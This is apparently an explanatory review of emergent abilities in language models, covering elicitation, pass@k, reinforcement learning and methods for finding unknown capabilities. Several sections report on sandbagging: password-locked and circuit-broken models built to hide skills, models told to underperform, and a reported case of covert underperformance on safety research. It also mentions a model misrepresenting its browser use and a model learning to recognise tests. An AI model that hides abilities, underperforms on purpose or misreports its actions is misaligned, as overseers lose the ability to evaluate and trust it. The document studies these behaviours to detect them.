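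Arora and Goyal helped design such a test, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). It used 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model was given a random topic and several random skills, and had to show all the skills in a few sentences on that topic. This is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write an answer with four skills. GPT-4 and a LLaMA-2 model graded the answers, and people checked some of the grades.

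Most models struggled to combine three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The test has only about 79 million sets of five skills, or 7.9 billion when each set is paired with a topic, which is too few for counting alone to show that an answer was new. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the skills and topics occur in ordinary text. They concluded that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, used a combination absent from its training data.

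These figures are uncertain because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 was also one of the graders, so it sometimes judged its own work. But copying probably doesn't explain most of the successes, since few people would have any reason to write two sentences about sewing that contain a red herring, a metaphor and a formal syllogism.

The result counts against the view that models can only repeat what they have read. It counts less against the sceptics' argument, because the model could have learned every skill from examples, including how to combine skills. Models also don't combine skills reliably, as their trouble with arithmetic in unfamiliar digits showed.

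### New organisation inside the model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply the standard of complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. On their view, a system has an emergent property when its parts become organised, suddenly or gradually, in a way that permits a new and much simpler description, which still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. Physicists and biologists do not usually treat surprise as evidence of emergence.

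They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in a case of emergence:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description
- the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them
- it finds a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities
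- what it acquires from one task helps it with different tasks

Krakauer and colleagues think claims of emergence need stricter evidence for language models than for water. Water molecules are alike and follow simple rules, so any complex pattern must come from their interactions. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters separately to fit a huge body of human knowledge, so complex behaviour could simply reflect complex data. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence in such systems "knowledge-in" and emergence in physics "knowledge-out". Knowledge-in emergence can still be genuine, as in the flocking of birds, but behaviour alone can't establish that it is. Even a sudden improvement is not enough, because a computer program may also do nothing useful until someone adds the last missing part.

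Under the standard Berti and colleagues adopt, evidence that an ability is emergent has to come from inside the model. They would check whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether one can then explain the behaviour without referring to individual parameters. They write that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have not been checked this way.

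One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without ever being shown one. But Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses this representation to choose legal moves, and they cite another study that describes it as a large collection of rules of thumb. A simple internal model of the board would meet their standard for emergence much better than such a collection.

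Off-by-one addition may be a better case. The mechanism that Ye and colleagues found can be described briefly and helps with several tasks, and the model lost the ability when they interfered with the mechanism. But the mechanism explains only part of what the model does, and the task is much simpler than programming or translation.

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence of emergent capabilities in language models is suggestive but incomplete. They are more doubtful about emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many different problems with a few compact ideas. They point out that a calculator is very capable but can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem.

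The complexity standard is more demanding than asking whether developers were surprised, and it explains why an ability learned from data can still be emergent. The sceptics' conclusion follows only if "emergent" means "not learned". The standard is less useful for predicting which abilities the next model will have, because an ability can have a simple internal mechanism and still be easy to predict. It could also apply very widely. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in a broad philosophical sense, since nobody can yet explain from their parameters what they encode, but they say the same of a simple network that classifies opinions as positive or negative.

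### Could a model develop an ability unknown to humans?

Nolfi conjectures that models trained to predict human text will not develop "alien" abilities, meaning ones unknown to humans. People shaped language with their own mental abilities, so the same abilities should be enough to understand it. A model that only has to predict text would not need to develop others.

He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It could test which moves helped it win and discover strategies that no human player had known. A language model can't experiment this way during pretraining. The conjecture still allows for superhuman performance, because a model can combine the knowledge of many people and process long texts without forgetting parts of them.

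In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that no person had proved before. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a new theorem is not a new kind of ability. Human mathematicians also prove new theorems, and if they can follow a proof step by step, it probably uses kinds of reasoning they already know. After learning to predict text, these systems were also trained further with reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn by trial and error, much as AlphaZero did. So even a completely alien method of proof would not show what prediction alone can produce.

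The conjecture is weaker for text that does not reflect how its writer thinks. A table of measurements, for example, reflects whatever someone measured, and a model might predict it better by learning a pattern the writer never noticed. Krakauer and colleagues mention evidence that language models can continue numerical records of changing systems without fine-tuning for that task. Scientists can do this too, with equations, so the ability is not alien, but it suggests that a model could learn something from text that the writers did not understand. Such an ability would be hard to recognise because nobody would know to test for it.

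### Three cases compared

The table applies the standards to GPT-2's translation, GPT-3's programming and GPT-4's addition in base 9.

| Standard | GPT-2: translating French | GPT-3: writing programs | GPT-4: adding in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models have it and smaller ones do not | Unclear; GPT-2 was poor at it and GPT-3 better | Unclear without scores from smaller versions on the same simple programs | Unclear; the test did not compare sizes of one model |
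| Nobody designed the training to produce it | Yes; OpenAI had filtered out non-English pages | Yes; OpenAI made no special effort to collect code | Probably, but the training data is secret |
| The training data contained nothing relevant | No; it included 10 megabytes of French and some translations | No; perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the scraped data was Python | Almost certainly not; textbooks explain base 9 |
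| It does not depend on in-context learning | No sign of this; the prompt contained example translations | Unclear; a plain description was sometimes enough | Unclear; GPT-4 got 23.4% right without examples, but instruction tuning may have helped |
| It combines skills in ways absent from the training data | Unknown | Plausible; Amodei recalls new programs but gives no figures | Plausible; GPT-4 applied the carrying rule to many different sums |
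| A new internal organisation explains it | Unknown for GPT-2; later models share features across languages | Unknown | Unknown for GPT-4; in base 8, Gemma partly reused a mechanism that serves other tasks |
| Humans do not have the ability | No | No | No |

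## Does a failed test show that an ability is missing?

A failed test shows only that a model did not do the task under the conditions of that test. The same model may succeed with a better prompt, more attempts, tools or a little fine-tuning. The more of these researchers try without success, the stronger the evidence that the ability is missing. But fine-tuning can also teach a model the ability it was meant to reveal.

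*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words like a professional, but may not put a French-English dictionary in the prompt.

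A model's test score is a lower bound on what it can do, as long as the model didn't get points by guessing or remembering the answers. A model that fails with many prompts may still have the ability, and a single better prompt can be enough to show it.

Some failures have little to do with the task. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gave 1,000 mathematics problems to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, the model reached the limit before finishing in 31% of its attempts, and those attempts usually counted as wrong. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the share fell to 6%.

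### From rewording to fine-tuning

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. The table lists the main methods, roughly from those that take the fewest resources to those that take the most.

| Method | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Almost nothing | PaLM translated better when the prompt named each language in that language |
| Worked examples | A longer prompt | One example raised GPT-4's score on base-8 sums from 60.2% to 97.3% |
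| Step-by-step reasoning | Longer answers | It more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K |
| Repeated attempts | A full answer each time | Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 |
| Tools | Software and many rounds of work | GPT-5.4 went from 2.5% to 98.8% in Brainfuck as an agent |
| Fine-tuning | Examples, computing power and access to the parameters | One example often restored most of a deliberately hidden skill |

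Even the first word of an answer can affect how well a model performs. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, asked small reasoning models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). The models usually answered directly, without checking their work. Making them start with "Okay" led to longer reasoning with more checks, and improved performance by up to 60%. But on simple questions about capital cities, longer reasoning made the models worse.

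### The mathematics of repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

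A model with a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt will usually look incapable in a single test, but it will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. It still has a 13% chance of failing all 100, so even a long run of failures doesn't rule out a low success rate.

The average score on a benchmark isn't enough to predict pass@k. Suppose a model solves 2% of problems at the first attempt. If it has a 2% chance on every problem, it will solve about 87% of them within 100 attempts. If it always solves the same 2% and never the others, it will still have solved only 2% after 100 attempts.

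Researchers also have to estimate p. The obvious method is to use c/n when c of n attempts succeed, but this makes the pass@k estimate too low on average. Chance makes c too high or too low, and because the curve flattens as p rises, an unlucky sample lowers the estimate more than a lucky one raises it. With a true p of 2% and 100 attempts, this method gives an average pass@100 of about 72% instead of 87%. The estimator that Chen and colleagues used for HumanEval avoids this bias.

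Chen and colleagues' results also show that pass@k can overstate how useful a model is. A high score means the model can produce a solution, but someone still has to recognise it. Codex-S solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems within 100 attempts when unit tests picked out the working program, but only 44.5% when the researchers instead chose the program the model had given the highest average probability per token.

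### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers usually don't know everything a model can do, so they can't tell whether their elicitation has missed an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities that they knew a model had. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

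The hidden abilities were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Explanations of mistakes in code also improved quickly, but stayed well below the level the model reached with the password.

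The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good examples but someone can check answers. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and was trained on 64 of the best from each round. This recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain mistakes. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

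Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid the abilities with a fairly short round of fine-tuning. When they trained very small models with the password from the start, recovering the abilities took two to four times as much data.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to make the hiding more robust. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues describe and reuse its two kinds of test model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). One kind has an ordinary password lock. The other is "circuit-broken", meaning that further training has also changed its internal activity when the password is missing. The table shows the accuracy that different methods recovered from two versions of Mistral, an open model.

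| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
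| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning did much worse on the password-locked models than a prompt with five examples, so the most resource-intensive method isn't always the strongest. But a five-example prompt failed on the circuit-broken base model. Someone who tried only that prompt would have put the model's accuracy at 27% instead of 61%. Trying several methods and reporting the best result is safer.

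Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models whose prompts told them to underperform. On MMLU, Mistral-24B scored 24% under these instructions. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered its score to 16%, but fine-tuning on four examples raised it to 68% on average. For Qwen3-32B, five examples in the prompt raised the score from 27% to 73%. Fine-tuning instead raised it to 64% on average, but scores varied greatly between runs.

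The method in the last row of the table starts by comparing a model's attention heads when it is trying to answer correctly and when it is underperforming. The researchers looked for heads whose activity had become less closely linked to that of the heads they normally vary with. Switching these heads off raised Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads left it at about 22%. The method in the table goes on to train a few parameters for each selected head. The comparison requires some idea of how the model behaves when it is trying, which an outside tester may not have. For the locked models, the researchers replaced real attempts with answers whose first words they had written themselves.

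A model may also underperform without being told to and without disclosing it, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with unit tests. This usually improves pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether it also adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

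Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

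For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model has a 50% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. The trained model solves 40% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 5% for the original. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves only 80%, while the original solves nearly all of them.

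Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound throughout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports their view with 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before the training and right after it. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

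Yang checked whether the reported crossovers were statistically reliable. To pass the test, the trained model had to be clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with the usual token limits, only one passed, by a narrow margin, and it failed once Yang allowed for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence.

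On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss, so the crossover happens in some models but is not a general rule.

The losses came from only 2% to 3% of the problems that the original models could solve. The same original model solved each of two mathematics competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. On problems it could no longer solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this pattern: training helps when a model's most common answer is right, but can do harm when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong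 one more often.

### Can training reach problems the model never solves?

Ordinary reinforcement learning has little to work with if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this with the formula that a common training method uses to decide how strongly to encourage each attempt:

(r − m) / (s + ε)

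Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m and s are the average and standard deviation of r over all attempts at the problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, r and m are both zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) worked around this in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based their problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots, and invented a new programming notation for it that no model could have seen. On one type of problem, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

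The researchers then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, it still solved less than 1%. Then it suddenly improved, and it eventually solved all the test problems. By default, each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the model made roughly 350,000 attempts during that slow period. This looks much more like the model learning a skill through practice than revealing one it already had.

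In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve within 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions, it is hard to say how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

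Gains can also occur without a teacher. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems improved results at up to 256 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary training makes some previously unsolved problems solvable, but most of these gains come early while the losses keep growing. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports one case in which the trained model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%.

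Longer training is only a partial answer. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a long training run whose developers reported progress on letter puzzles that the original model had done badly on. But the resulting model was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test on competition mathematics. It may have gained ability in one area and lost some in another.

The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term "capability expansion" for problems that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. No experiment can directly establish that a model would never solve a problem. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so almost any model would write a correct solution if it had unlimited attempts. A limit of 256 attempts is a practical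 choice. A model with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt has a 2.5% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts and a 34% chance within 4,096.

On the evidence so far, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but the model stops solving a few problems that it previously solved only rarely. It can add abilities when the model gets partial credit or other help with problems it can't yet solve. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about how much the largest developers add with their far longer training.

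### Are the lost solutions really gone?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models lose solutions partly because of the examples they train on. A worked solution usually shows the path that succeeded without explaining why the writer chose it over others. Nguyen and colleagues call these unexplained choices "forks in the road", and think these choices teach a model to commit to one path for irrelevant reasons.

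To test this, the researchers fine-tuned small models to work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions. Each solution began with a choice between two chains, only one of which led to the right variable. As training went on, pass@1 improved, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts rose and then fell. When the training solutions instead worked backwards from the target, the model had no choice to make and the decline disappeared. They saw the same difference with reinforcement learning, so the training method alone can't explain the loss.

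They also fine-tuned models on mathematics solutions, half in ordinary language and half in Python. Models that saw both kinds of solution for every problem kept most of their range. Models that saw only one kind for each problem lost much more of it, even though the overall mix was the same.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a model still had much of the ability it had lost on the test. When they made it start each attempt with one of its eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random, it recovered a good part of its earlier pass@k. Yang gave trained models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, but most of the lost problems stayed unsolved. A bad first step may keep a model from reaching some solutions, while in other cases the training has changed the model's reasoning throughout.

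### When fine-tuning teaches instead of revealing

Codex is a clear case of teaching, since it trained on 100 billion tokens of code. Its HumanEval score doesn't prove that the original GPT model, which solved none of the problems, could already program that well. At the other extreme, a single example can't teach a model to program, so an ability that returns after one example must have been there before. Most fine-tuning falls between these extremes, and researchers have several ways to tell whether it taught the model an ability or brought out one it already had.

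One way to check whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or revealed an existing one is to train on one subject and test on another. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a password-locked model on examples from one area of mathematics and recovered its performance in the others. This also worked between programming and mathematics, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from one subject can't supply the knowledge needed for a different one, so the model must have had it already. The check is weaker for general skills such as careful reasoning, which a model could learn in one subject and use in another.

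The training examples can also be worse than the performance researchers hope to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models did better than Llama 7B, so they can't have learned the extra skill by copying its answers. But they fell short of their own best level, so poor examples can leave part of an ability hidden.

A third check is to give the original model many attempts before training it, as with the 29 GSM8K problems. If it sometimes solves a problem, the training has made it more reliable at something it could already do. Answer format needs a separate check, because a model can lose points for a correct answer in the wrong format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short training mainly improved the format and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

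Researchers could also give the same fine-tuning to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability. For programming, that could be the model trained on pre-1931 text. If it improved as much as a modern model, the examples would probably be teaching the skill. If only the modern model improved, it must have started with something relevant, although that might be general knowledge that made the skill easier to learn.

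## How can one search for abilities nobody has thought to test?

Researchers look for unknown abilities by collecting tasks from many people, trying a model in fields where nobody uses it, having other models invent tasks, studying what users ask for, and comparing models' internal features. None of these methods covers everything a model can do. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how much a search has missed, but only if the search's prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter, and they rarely are.

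To measure a named ability, such as addition in base 8, a researcher writes problems, scores the answers and calculates a success rate. A search for an unnamed ability starts without problems or a scoring rule, so people have to come up with inputs that might bring out something new and notice it in the output. Anything they notice is only a candidate, which then needs an ordinary test. GPT-3's users searched this way unintentionally when they discovered step-by-step reasoning.

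### Asking many people for tasks

BIG-Bench, the source of many reported emergent abilities, is the best-known attempt to collect ideas for tests from many people. Several hundred researchers contributed tasks, so it covers far more subjects than one team would have thought of.

A person still had to think of every task. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) argues that task collections made by people take a lot of work, keep to categories fixed in advance and leave out whatever their makers didn't think of. Newer models may also get nearly every task right, and the tasks then reveal little about them.

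The form of a task can also limit what people learn from it. BIG-Bench includes film recommendation, but only as a multiple-choice question. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to compare language models with real recommendation systems, which predict ratings, so they had to design their own test.

### Trying a model in a new field

Ganguli and colleagues gave language models a person's age, gender and occupation, along with the person's ratings of several films from 1 to 5, and had them predict the person's rating of another film. The largest model had a typical error of 0.94 points, slightly better than the 0.98 from predicting each film's average rating. The best purpose-built system had an error of 0.82. Nobody had trained the language model to recommend films, yet it had learned something about people's tastes. They estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best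 system, so the discovery had no practical use.

The researchers oppose using language models to predict reoffending, but they tested one on the task with records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each prompt described a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Before the question, the prompt included 50 other cases with the correct answers. The researchers counted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, depending on which it gave the higher probability.

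The largest model was nearly as accurate as the risk-scoring algorithm COMPAS. To measure racial bias, the researchers looked at defendants who did not reoffend and compared how often each system had wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means that both groups faced this error equally often.

| System | Wrong predictions of reoffending, Black defendants relative to white |
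|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.92 |
| Largest model, race left out of the prompt | 1.50 |
| Largest model, race included | 2.21 |

The model was therefore less biased than COMPAS on this measure when the prompt left out race, and more biased when the prompt included it. Even with race included, the model made this error for 30% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% for COMPAS.

Ganguli and colleagues list several caveats. The records contain errors and biases, so the results may not carry over to real courts. Many other measures of fairness exist, and no algorithm can satisfy them all at once. COMPAS is also proprietary, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

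The model may not have needed any special skill to get this close. Ganguli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice did about as well as COMPAS when given similar descriptions. Still, a few lines of text and 50 examples were enough to turn a general language model into a crude risk-scoring tool. This method takes few resources per field, but it misses abilities in any field that nobody tries.

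### Models that invent tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune automated the search by having one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles. Their method, Automated Capability Discovery, repeats these steps:

1. The scientist reads a random selection of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new group of related tasks as a Python program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
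3. The system finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist throws out the proposal unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks that remain, reasoning step by step.
5. A program scores answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the others. The archive then lists the task as a capability if the subject solves it consistently, or as a failure if it consistently does not.

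With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad areas, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online, but it failed at some much simpler tasks, such as doing three arithmetic operations in a row.

In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Lu and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with people's own judgements of the answers, using the F1 score:

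F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the automatic scorer's accepted answers that people also accepted, and R is the share of people's accepted answers that the scorer also accepted. Perfect agreement would give a score of 1, and the actual score was 0.86. The scorer was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks. This lower agreement is a serious weakness in a search for surprising abilities, because many of those would show up on difficult tasks.

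One of the paper's examples of success illustrates the problem. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view is only 5 units tall. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5. Both the task and the answer contradict themselves, yet the paper presents the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

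What the method finds also depends on which model does the searching.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks in 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

Claude proposed more unusual tasks, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists. However, a task only has to be new to the archive, so many of the capabilities counted as discoveries would surprise nobody. The experiments also tested only single text answers, so they missed anything a model can do only with tools or over a long conversation.

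*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the company Sakana AI, changes the models as well as the tasks. Its system combines the parameters of existing models, makes small random changes and keeps models that solve different tasks from the rest. A scientist model makes the tasks harder, easier or just different. The system drops tasks that no model can solve, which removes many faulty ones but could also remove a valid task just beyond the current models' abilities.

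Dai and colleagues measure coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Eight models developed from Qwen2.5 7B beat a single model with 72 billion parameters by 9.8% on average, but the group had eight attempts at each question while the large model had one. When the researchers gave an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts, the group beat it by only 0.6%. Most of the group's advantage over the large model may therefore have come from the extra attempts rather than new abilities.

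Other systems search a narrower area. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a subject into a hierarchy of skills, then chooses the tests that give the most information about the tested model's strengths and weaknesses. Its experiments used a fixed list of skills. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for groups of related failures instead of new abilities. Researchers can also set no task at all, as in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), which used prompts with no topic, some of them only punctuation marks. Each family of models tended to write about different subjects, but what a model writes about by default can be very different from what it can do.

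### Learning from real use

Users try things that no researcher would think of, but a company can't have its staff read millions of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to summarise them instead. A model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. The system turns these notes into vectors and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a short description, and staff can browse the groups from broad to narrow.

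Clio found that web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million conversations with Claude, at just over 10%. It also found thousands of smaller groups, including people who wanted help interpreting dreams, modelling traffic or running fantasy role-playing games. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

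Clio protects privacy by discarding groups with too few conversations or users, so it misses the rarest uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. In a sample of a million, that minimum would hide any use found in less than 0.005% of conversations. The first request to GPT-3 for a web page would not have shown up. Even a group large enough to appear shows only that people want something, so someone still has to test how well the model does it.

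Clio depends on people having already used a model, but developers can test a new model on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user message. A model that OpenAI had not yet released then wrote the next reply, and an automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.

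When Williams and colleagues tried this audit on past releases, they found what they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI could have discovered this before release if it had used the method at the time. The behaviour was fairly common, and it was the only significant new one they know of in ChatGPT during that period, so the result is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch rarer ones.

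One could use the same approach to look for new abilities, but old conversations are less suitable for this because people stop asking a model for things they learn it can't do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that past conversations may not match how people will use a more capable model.

### Comparing models from the inside

A new ability might also leave a trace inside a model. Model diffing compares the internal features of two models, often the same model before and after further training, to find what has changed. Researchers have used it to study models with deliberately hidden behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned during training to recognise tests.

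A crosscoder is a small network that learns one list of features for two models. It receives both models' internal activity on the same text and has to reconstruct it from a few features at a time. Each feature has one vector for model A and one for model B. If a and b are the lengths of these vectors, then

share belonging to A = a / (a + b)

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and a value near 0.5 means that both models use it about equally. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because they help reconstruct both models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model. In tests on artificial data, this version found more of the real differences but usually also reported more false ones.

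They then compared models from different companies. A feature found only in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had its own feature linked to claims of American superiority. In another comparison, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Making these features stronger or weaker changed the models' answers as expected.

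Nobody had to name these tendencies before the search, but they are not skills. An ability such as programming probably involves many features, most of which the model also uses for other things, so a change in ability may not show up as one new feature. A crosscoder also can't learn a feature that never becomes active on the text used to train it.

It can also be hard to tell whether further training created a feature, since the feature may look new only because researchers compared the models on new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to separate the two effects by introducing the new text and the new model at different stages and seeing when the feature changes.

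Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning affects only a narrow range of behaviour. Their version gives more weight to differences between the two models. They tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts, and it reliably found features that caused the new behaviour. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the researchers knew what they should find.

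### What a search with no findings can rule out

Suppose 1,000 independent prompts show no instance of a particular ability. If the ability appeared in a share p of all such prompts, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If an ability appears in none of 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%. For n prompts, the bound is roughly 3/n. A rate below the bound can still produce a very large number of cases once millions of people use the model.

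| Prompts with no instance | 95% upper bound on the rate | Instances this allows in 100 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |

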